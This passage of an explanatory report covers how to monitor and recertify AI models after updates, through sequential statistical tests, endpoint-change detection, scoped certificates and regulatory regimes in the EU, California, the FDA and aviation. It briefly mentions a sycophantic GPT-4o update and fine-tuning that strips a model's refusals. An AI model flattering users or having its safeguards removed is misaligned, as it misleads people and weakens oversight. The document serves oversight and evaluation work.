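If an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test and runs an independent test every week on a model that never changes, the probability of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and the average is 2.6 false alarms a year. Splitting one test into categories also raises the risk. An evaluator who separately tests 12 independent categories of harm, each with a 5% risk, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a single round.

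One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 52, which keeps the risk of a false alarm over the whole year at or below 5%. However, this raises the number of prompts needed each week to tell 2% from 3% from 3,800 to about 8,400 per version.

Evaluators can also mislead themselves within one test if they check the results every few answers and stop when the results look conclusive. Usama and Qadir simulated an evaluator who recalculates a standard 95% upper bound after every five samples and passes the model once the bound drops below 2%. Of the models whose true rate was exactly 2%, 33% passed at some point, although the nominal error rate was 5%.

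### A monitor that is valid at every step

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published an account of sequential tests, in which the evaluator looks at each result as it arrives and stops when the evidence is strong enough. These tests are based on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is under one failure rate than under another.

The evaluator chooses a reference failure rate *p*₀, which the model is supposed to meet, and a higher rate *p*₁ that would cause concern. The evaluator then keeps a running product that starts at 1, multiplying it by *p*₁/*p*₀ after each failure and by (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) after each success. The monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false alarm.

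If the true failure rate equals the reference rate, the expected value of each factor is

*p*₀ × (*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) = 1.

The product then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a plan to stop at $20 would be worth more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. With α at 0.05 and the alarm at 20, an unchanged model has at most a 5% chance of ever causing a false alarm, even if the evaluator checks after every answer for years. A true rate below the reference makes false alarms even less likely. Balachandran relies on this inequality and on work from 1970 by Herbert Robbins, who used related ideas to construct confidence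 intervals that stay valid at every step. Usama and Qadir rely on both as well.

Take a reference rate of 2% and an alternative of 5%. Each failure multiplies the product by 2.5, and each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.9694. Four failures in a row at the start would raise it to 39 and trigger the alarm. If the true rate has risen to 5%, the logarithm of the product grows on average by

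0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln 0.9694 ≈ 0.0163 per trial.

The logarithm of the product takes roughly 184 trials to reach ln 20 ≈ 3.00. The true average is up to 56 trials higher, because the product can cross the threshold only on a failure and usually overshoots it.

The alternative rate determines which increases the monitor can detect. With these settings, the product tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 3.3%, so a rise from 2% to 3% would probably never cause an alarm. A monitor with 3% as its alternative would detect that rise after about 1,350 trials. An evaluator who does not know what rate to expect can run several monitors with different alternatives and average their products. An average of fair games is also a fair game, so the same guarantee holds.

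A long period of good behavior makes this monitor slow to detect a later change. After 5,000 trials at the 2% reference rate, the product is typically so small that the monitor would need another 3,900 trials to detect a jump to 5%. The evaluator can restart the monitor at every announced update, but that does not help with unannounced ones. In 1954 E. S. Page published the CUSUM method, which amounts to resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This method will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so the evaluator sets the alarm level according to how far apart false alarms should be. With an alarm level of 10,000, false alarms are on average at least 10,000 trials apart, and the monitor would detect a jump to 5% within about 600 trials, no matter how long the model had behaved well beforehand.

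The guarantee also depends on the reference rate. If the evaluator estimated it from 3,800 prompts and found 2%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.4%, and a true rate above the reference makes false alarms more likely than α. It is safer to use the highest failure rate that the certificate allows as the reference. The evaluator also has to draw prompts at random from the same pool throughout, because if testers switch to better attacks halfway, those attacks may cause an alarm even if the model hasn't changed. Testing also has to continue, because *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that a finite test cannot by itself bound what happens after observation ends.

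### Is the hosted model still the one tested?

Counting failures takes many prompts because failures are rare. Comparing ordinary answers can reveal a change much sooner, although it does not show whether the model has become more or less safe. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a statistical test of whether two sources produce the same distribution of answers to a set of prompts. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can compare a hosted service with the published weights. For a closed model, the evaluator can only compare current answers with ones saved earlier from the same service, so evaluators who want to use the method later have to save a sample on the day of the safety test.

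The evaluator collects several answers to each prompt from both sources. To measure how similar two answers are, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then calculates

*D* = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If both samples come from the same model, answers are as similar between the samples as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* could be by chance, the evaluator repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two samples and recalculates *D*. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

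With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against versions of five models that had been compressed or given a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. It was much weaker against the mildest compression, to 16 bits per weight. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

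In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at full precision or at 16 bits. The researchers set the risk of a false alarm at 1% per endpoint, so chance would explain fewer than one of the eleven. Some endpoints differed from the original model by more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. The researchers disclose this and say that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

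Checks can be far cheaper if the service reports log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average log probabilities over time. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for model equality testing. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

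The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a change. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The count may be too low, because the researchers reported a change only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The method's main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

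Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes from a model's text output alone. At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time, even after a slight change to the model. For some prompts, though, two tokens are almost tied, so the first token varies, and a slight change can make the model produce one of them every time. They find these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce different answers, then watch whether the mix of answers shifts. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only text, and they tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

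None of these tests shows what changed or whether it matters, and a harmless software upgrade can look just like new weights. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between the statistical distance and the difference in accuracy on a coding test (R² = 0.39). *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers' sampling settings and default system prompts also alter answers. Its test therefore looks for answers that would be unusual under all of a range of legitimate configurations. It checks answers individually because a provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model.

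A change that affects only a small fraction of requests is hard to detect in a sample of ordinary size. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two affected ones. And if a provider weakens a filter that reacts only to dangerous requests, the reply to a harmless prompt such as "x" stays the same. Detecting a change is therefore a good reason to run a proper safety test, but finding no change is not enough to renew an old test result.

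### Scoped certificates

Every useful update fails a model equality test, because its purpose is to change something. In November 2026, Usama and Qadir proposed testing whether an update changed only what the developer meant to change. Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs where the update may alter the model's decisions, such as medical questions, and publishes a cryptographic hash of the declaration so that nobody can redraw the region later. After training, the evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same traffic and measures the leakage:

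leakage = the share of inputs outside the declared region on which the two versions decide differently.

The measurement doesn't require known right answers because it only compares the two versions. A sequential test based on Ville's inequality then certifies that the leakage is below a limit such as 5%. The certificate must also state what share of traffic the region covers, since a region that included all traffic would have no leakage. If an update has no leakage, a test for a 2% limit chosen in advance can certify it after 172 samples, and no valid test could do so with fewer than about 149. The proposal is meant partly for regulators who exempt changes that a developer declared in advance.

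Usama and Qadir tried this on a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions. They fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples of medical questions, legal questions or a new rule for filing science and technology news under "Business". They also trained "anchored" versions, which were penalized for departing from the old model's answers on a separate set of prompts. The table shows the leakage with ordinary training and with a moderate penalty.

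| Update | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, anchored | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Filing rule | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Average accuracy can hide this leakage. Qwen's ordinary medical update raised accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its answers to them switched between right and wrong.

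The filing rule leaked so much partly because the training questions always listed the options in the same order. "Business" was always option C, so the models became more likely to choose C on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, and adding anchoring reduced it to 1.8%.

None of the ordinary updates in the table could pass a 5% limit. With a penalty strength chosen for each case, all six anchored updates passed after between 200 and 1,750 samples. Anchoring reduced Qwen's small gain on medical questions, but both models kept almost all of the large change that the filing rule was meant to produce.

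A 5% limit is loose for safety. If a model fails on 2% of unsafe requests, an update that changes 5% of its decisions on them could raise the failure rate to 7%. The risk is greater when unsafe requests are a small part of the traffic, because the model could then change its decision on all of them and still pass. Similarly, in an experiment with false facts, one anchored update to Qwen leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers in one group of factual questions. Usama and Qadir therefore recommend a separate certificate for each group of inputs that matters.

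Refusals are an obvious candidate for a separate certificate. On 720 unsafe requests, the medical updates changed 1.4% to 2.1% of the refusal decisions, and anchoring made no measurable difference. Changing only the batch size altered up to 1.0% of the decisions, so a provider could not certify a limit well below 1% without removing that noise.

The method does not yet work for open-ended chat. No update passed even a 10% limit, because changing the batch size altered the substance of more than 11% of an unchanged model's replies. The limits also add up over successive updates, so after 20 updates with 5% leakage each, the certificates no longer guarantee anything about the difference from the original model. The actual drift can be much smaller than the sum of the limits. After four successive updates, Qwen's decisions outside the declared regions had changed on 19.0% of inputs with ordinary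 training and on 4.3% with anchoring.

### Guarantees about the weights

A scoped certificate requires a new test after each update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to guarantee that an update will meet a chosen standard, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task, before the developer trains it. The method calculates a region around the current weights in which every model meets that standard. The developer can then train on any data with any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside it.

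To find the region, the researchers give each weight a range instead of a single value. They carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer, which gives a worst-case score for all the models in the region at once. An optimization procedure then widens the ranges as far as the standard allows. Calculating the bounds once takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

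Checking the standard on a finite sample also requires a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin is √(ln(1/β) / (2*N*)), where *N* is the number of test examples and β is the error probability. With β at 5%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 examples.

The bounds become looser with every layer, so in a deep network the weights in the early layers can hardly change. In their language-model experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained only a single layer on top to classify hate speech or sentiment. A safe region can also be too small for a model to learn a new task. In one digit-recognition experiment, accuracy on a new task was only 20%, but it rose to 73% when the researchers used sample data from that task to decide which weights could change.

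Usama and Qadir tested scoped certificates on models with up to 72 billion weights, so their method is closer to practical use, at least for models that choose between fixed options. But both methods' guarantees cover only average behavior on a particular kind of input. An update could stay within either guarantee and still make the model vulnerable to a rare prompt that nobody sampled, so evaluators would have to attack the new version to find out.

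## When a changed model must be assessed again

No one has the resources to attack every version of every model at full depth, so developers, auditors and regulators need a rule for when to stop relying on an old result. Three kinds of trigger can start a new assessment. The first is the passing of a set period, whether or not anything has changed. The second is a known event, such as a release, a new tool or a serious incident. The third is an alarm, raised when monitoring detects an unannounced change in behaviour.

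A programme that relies on only one kind of trigger for reassessment will miss a lot. An annual test would probably have missed OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which was live for less than a week. A rule requiring reassessment only when the weights change would have missed the serving faults that made Claude worse in the summer of 2025. Alarms cover only behaviour someone thought to monitor. Testing on fixed dates is still useful even for an unchanged model, because attackers keep learning and computing power gets cheaper.

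### How often to look

Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes. An auditor would examine a company's governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each prompt a review of whether the company's controls worked and its decision was sound. Automated monitoring would cover what changes fastest, such as configurations and API responses, and would raise an alert when a system departs from its certified settings. One lead auditor would combine the findings.

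*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) is a framework for deciding whether an organisation may keep using an AI system. It divides the work into four activities: calendar review, continuous monitoring, event-triggered reassessment and scheduled challenge. In a scheduled challenge, someone independent deliberately makes things go wrong, for example by feeding the system hostile inputs, cutting off a service it depends on or disabling the monitor. This fills a gap in any scheme that relies on alarms, because a monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one that has detected no problems.

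Srivastava sets the intensity of monitoring mainly by how much harm a failure could do. A system whose failures could be severe or irreversible never drops below the second of four tiers, even if its controls are verified and its evidence is current. If the controls are weak or the evidence is out of date, it moves to the top tier. Speed of change and severity of harm are both sensible criteria, since judging by speed alone would give too little monitoring to a hospital's dosing system that changes once a year. Neither proposal has much evidence for its intervals. Srivastava calls the framework's intervals and thresholds illustrative and says nobody has validated them.

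### Certificates that lapse

The holder of an ordinary certificate can keep citing the result until the certificate expires or someone shows that the result is wrong. Brundage and colleagues want to reverse this default through live certification. A live certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users reach the model, and defines which changes are material. The company keeps a current record of those conditions and warns the auditor of planned changes. After a material change, the auditor flags or downgrades the certificate until a review is complete. A public tracker could show each company's current status.

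Certification in other fields offers precedents. Companies with information-security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that no longer meets its requirements after a change must seek an amended approval. But AI models change more often than most certified products, and some changes in their behaviour are gradual. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting. If every prompt edit suspended a certificate, the certificate would be suspended most of the time and buyers would learn to ignore its status.

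Srivastava adds the safeguard that permission to use a system cannot outlast the evidence it depends on. A one-year authorisation that relies on a jailbreak test with a three-month expiry therefore lasts three months unless someone repeats the test.

### Reopening only part of an evaluation

A material change to a model doesn't always require a full new evaluation. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats an evaluation as a chain of claims, each about a particular system, set of cases, set of conditions, outcome and period. If an update changes a claim's subject, conditions or assumptions, that claim must be assessed again.

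Reynolds describes an invented law firm that wants an AI application to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. On 200 requests about termination clauses, one reviewed memo has a substantive defect. The 95% upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the firm's limit of 3%, so the firm may use that exact version for that type of request. If the supplier replaces the model, the firm can keep its rule for selecting requests, its lists of the legal authorities a good memo must cite and its scoring method, but it has to produce and score new memos because the old ones came from a different model. If the supplier won't freeze the version or say what changed, the firm should authorise a narrower use or none.

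Srivastava turns the same idea into a register. For each piece of evidence, the register lists the components it depends on, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data, and how much it depends on each. The size of a change then determines what happens to the evidence by default.

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
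| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

A review requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing authorisation until a stated deadline, but it cannot support a new decision. Invalid evidence supports nothing, and the claim it backed becomes unresolved. If a record lists no dependencies, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, so an organisation gains nothing by leaving the list blank.

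Partial retesting is safe only if the list of dependencies is right, and people easily overlook the indirect ones. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the hypothetical example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. If the first system's supplier recalibrates it and makes it more accurate, the second system's alarms may go off at the wrong times, even though the second system hasn't changed.

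Human review can have the same weakness. Suppose the firm's lawyers caught 90% of the old model's errors, most of which were invented citations. A better model might invent fewer citations but leave out important cases, and omissions are much harder to notice. The lawyers would follow the same review procedure, but the 90% figure would no longer apply. Reynolds makes this point about comparisons between systems, and it applies equally to an update. Evidence about a safeguard that responds to the model's output should therefore count as critically dependent on the model.

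*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to argue that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer shows that the update went through a formal change procedure, that safety scores did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and that live safety indicators stayed within preset limits. An audit trail records who approved the revised case.

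Comparing scores is the weak step, because a small test will often miss a real decline, making it easier for a developer to argue that there was none. For systems without a reliable standard of correctness, Lee and colleagues recommend a non-inferiority test, in which the developer must show that any decline is smaller than a stated margin. Updates should have to meet that standard too. Each update should also be compared with the version that the auditor certified, because a series of small declines can each pass and add up to a large one.

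### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The reassessment rules in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

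A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance. A change to the intended purpose also counts. *Recital 128*, on the same site, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples and says the changed system should be treated as a new AI system. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them at the outset.

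The CERRE paper shows how much the Act's definition of substantial modification leaves open, using the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to judge existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or receives an update in which the vendor has replaced the underlying language model. Each of these changes could affect who gets an interview. The answer depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated, so providers can choose strategically how broadly to write it. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and they have an interest in clear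 and limited duties, but the ambiguity is in the Act itself. The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

For most uses on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore write a broad plan for future changes, approve the plan and later decide that an update falls within it. An outside authority would normally look at those decisions only after the system was on the market.

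Some systems need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government designates to assess products. Article 44, in the European Commission's online text, limits these certificates to four years for systems on the list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and five years for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I). The notified body can extend them after a reassessment. Four years is a very long time for a language model, so in practice, keeping assessments current depends mainly on the duty to reassess a system after a substantial modification.

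None of this applies yet. The rules have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to a law firm's briefing, William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the first of these deadlines, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026).

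### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as GPT or Llama, which have no single intended purpose to assess. Anyone who modifies such a model might become the provider of a new one, with a provider's legal duties. The European Commission's guidelines set a high threshold for this. Its *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

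Modifiers often don't know how much computing power the original model took. According to the law firm Freshfields, they should then use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other models. A modifier who exceeds the threshold must meet the documentation duties for the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new model does too. The modifier must then also notify the Commission and meet the Act's safety duties, which include adversarial testing, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick.

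Very few modifications come close to this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Since computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Usama and Qadir's medical update, which changed many of the same model's decisions outside medicine, used 2,000 questions. Even if each question had 1,000 tokens and training went through them five times, the total would be 10 million tokens, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. Removing a model's refusals also takes little computing power.

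In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS reads the guidelines less rigidly. It says the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the computing threshold is only an indication. On that reading, the Commission could treat someone as a provider for stripping the safeguards from a very capable model, even if doing so took little compute. Modifiers would have little reason to expect this from the FAQ's wording.

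The threshold also does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission treats a developer's further training of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, never as a new model. The developer's duties continue throughout the lifecycle, but further training does not restart them. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in a year would all count as one model.

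The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills some of this gap. Its signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, give the AI Office a report for each model with systemic risk, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident and better evaluation methods. Better evaluation methods can reopen the assessment of a model that has not changed.

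If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the EU. Under the Code, an update for other triggers is due within a reasonable time. Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, which is often hard to fit into developers' release schedules. According to Mills, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

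### California, company policies and a private standard

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. These larger developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

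The law does not define a substantial modification, so each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. This avoids a fixed numerical threshold that would soon be out of date, and outsiders can at least hold a company to its own definition. But the companies writing these definitions also have the most to gain from making them narrow.

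The companies' own policies have used all three kinds of trigger. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold in areas relevant to risk, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The second condition is one of the few rules that cover the build-up of small changes. The version of February 2026 commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how the model affects the last report's analysis, as it did for Mythos 5.1 in September.

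In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 framework calls for a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Neither condition would clearly cover an update that weakens a model's safeguards without making it more capable.

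The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers changes in how people can use a model. Allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a major feature requires a new assessment if the old report no longer reasonably applies. A small update needs one only if the model's capabilities increase unexpectedly. OpenAI can discover such an increase only by testing, so the rule depends on routine automated tests of every update. Under all three policies, the company itself decides whether a change requires a new assessment.

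AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, requires an outside tester to repeat the technical tests, including adversarial ones, at least every three months. Each certificate lasts a year. Of these schemes, AIUC-1 comes closest to scheduled third-party recertification. It applies to a company's agent product, so a test of a customer-service agent does not certify the general-purpose model behind it.

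### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar problem with medical software that improves through retraining. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, so a company that retrains its software every few months would have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

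The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, retraining, tests and their pass marks, and the release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

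Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new types of scanner, provided that it still detects at least 92% of strokes in an independent set of scans and does no worse for older patients. The manufacturer could then release the update without a new application. The plan would not cover releasing an update that failed either test, or using the program to look for tumours.

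The law also limits drift between products. To get clearance for a new device by comparing it with an older one, a manufacturer can use only the version of the older device that the FDA cleared, before any planned changes. Otherwise, each device could be slightly worse than the last and still be cleared.

AI developers could copy much of this. They could publish the planned change, the tests and the pass marks before training, and a regulator could review how broad the plan is. For most high-risk systems in the EU, nobody outside the company does such a review. Usama and Qadir's scoped certificates would be one way to test whether an update had stayed within its plan.

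But a stroke detector performs one task, and its error rate can be measured. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its developer often retrains it to add abilities that nobody can fully list in advance. Unlike patients' scans, attackers also adapt to defeat the model. A plan could therefore cover a narrower refusal policy, a lower-precision numerical format or a new language, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a much more capable model without fresh adversarial tests.

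### Modifications to certified aircraft

Aviation regulators deal with derivatives as well as updates. Airlines keep aircraft for decades, and many companies other than the original maker modify them. No design can enter commercial service in the US or the EU without a type certificate. Anyone other than the original maker needs a supplemental type certificate to make a major change to a certified design. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses this system as a model for regulating fine-tuned AI.

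The regulator first classifies the change by its effects. A minor change has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, balance, strength or reliability, and needs a simpler approval. A major change, such as new wingtips that save fuel, requires tests of how the part affects the whole aircraft. The investigation concentrates on the new part and the areas it affects, much as Reynolds suggests for AI evaluations. A change extensive enough to require a nearly complete new investigation needs a new type certificate.

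Aviation also assesses a design separately from each aircraft built to it. In the US, the design's type certificate has no fixed expiry date, but a typical small aircraft needs an inspection every year. If a dangerous fault appears in one aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration can issue an airworthiness directive that requires the owners of every aircraft with the same fault to correct it. A similar system for AI would require action on every deployment of the same weights when a new universal jailbreak was found, and separate regular checks of each company's prompts, tools and filters.

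The principle that whoever modifies a product must test the whole modified product carries over well to fine-tuning, but aviation's means of enforcing it do not. Aviation authorities know who owns each aircraft and can ground it, but nobody keeps such a register of model files, which anyone can copy and alter. Engineers can usually work out which parts of an aircraft a new wingtip affects, whereas the side effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. A modifier also needs information about the original design, which downstream developers often lack, as Williams and colleagues point out.

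The table compares the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027 or 2028) | Substantial modification | Before the modified system goes on sale or into use | Provider for most listed uses, notified body for some systems |
| Notified body's certificate | Date | Four or five years at most | Notified body |
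| EU Code of Practice | Deliberate material change | Before the change reaches the EU market | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Date, for the most capable models | Six months, with exceptions | Developer, which reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | New or substantially modified model | By release | Developer, with penalties through the attorney general |
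| Anthropic's policy of February 2026 | Date | Three to six months | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases |
| AIUC-1 | Date | Three months for tests, one year for the certificate | Outside tester and auditor |
| FDA change plan | Planned change | Before the update's release | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised |
| Supplemental type certificate | Major change to an aircraft design | Before the modified aircraft enters service | Aviation authority |
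| Live certification (proposal) | Failure of a stated condition | Immediate flag, then review | Independent auditor |

### Objections and replies

Brundage and colleagues concede that AI has no consensus on how large a change must be before it is material, whereas financial auditors have established thresholds. One answer is to judge materiality against the certificate's limit. If a certificate allows a failure rate of 3% and the last test found 2%, a change that might add 1.5 percentage points is material. Under a limit of 5% it would not be, provided the 2% estimate is precise. A numerical limit therefore provides much of the definition of a material change. This doesn't help where a developer has set no number, as with Anthropic's more serious biological threshold.

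Even a clear limit can fail if people judge each change separately. In Srivastava's table, a patch never leads to more than a review. If 12 monthly patches each added 0.1 percentage points, a failure rate of 2% would rise to 3.2% within a year without any required retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the framework does not model this build-up and recommends a limit on cumulative change. Anthropic's old six-month rule was a crude version of such a limit. Regular tests against the certified version would be better because they measure the total change directly.

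Cost is a more serious problem for small developers. A university group or a two-person company can fine-tune a model in an afternoon but cannot pay for weeks of adversarial testing. Williams and colleagues worry that broad duties would discourage useful work and overwhelm regulators. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and with duties on the original developers, who can test how easily others could make their models dangerous.

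If that proves insufficient, they suggest targeting modifiers who knowingly make a significant change to the safeguards of a model that the law already regulates, or who have other reasons to think the risk may have become unacceptable, such as a warning from the original developer or a large gain on tasks in high-risk fields. These modifiers would have to register, and show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with it. A hospital that teaches a model its own terminology would usually have neither duty. The criteria fit the evidence on fine-tuning better than a threshold based on computing power does, although they would miss someone who weakens a model's refusals by accident and never tests for it. The criteria would also do little about anonymous uploaders, who are unlikely to register.

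Any rule that treats major changes more strictly gives companies a reason to call their changes minor. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous this can be. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep the extra training for pilots short. In January 2021 it admitted, in an agreement with the US Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the plane. The software could act at much lower speeds than the FAA's training specialists believed, and the specialists left it out of their report on what pilots needed to learn. Two crashes involving the software killed 346 people.

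Aviation had an experienced regulator with legal powers, so AI rules that let developers classify their own changes need additional checks. A regulator could require a public log of every change, including those the developer considers minor, and have an independent auditor reclassify a random sample. The rules could also favour testing by default, as Srivastava's rule does for evidence with no listed dependencies. Outsiders can run cheap statistical tests that detect when a hosted model's answers have shifted. If these tests repeatedly find changes missing from the log, the regulator has good reason to stop relying on the developer's classifications.

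## Measured delays between release and evaluation

If providers published complete logs of their model changes, anyone could measure recertification lag by counting the days from each change to the first published assessment of the changed model. Without such logs, no published study appears to have measured this lag. Researchers have instead measured related delays, such as how long outside testers have with a model before its release, how soon reports appear after the release, and how old the models in research papers are. These delays are only proxies for recertification lag because they are measured between different events.

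### Outside testers' access before release

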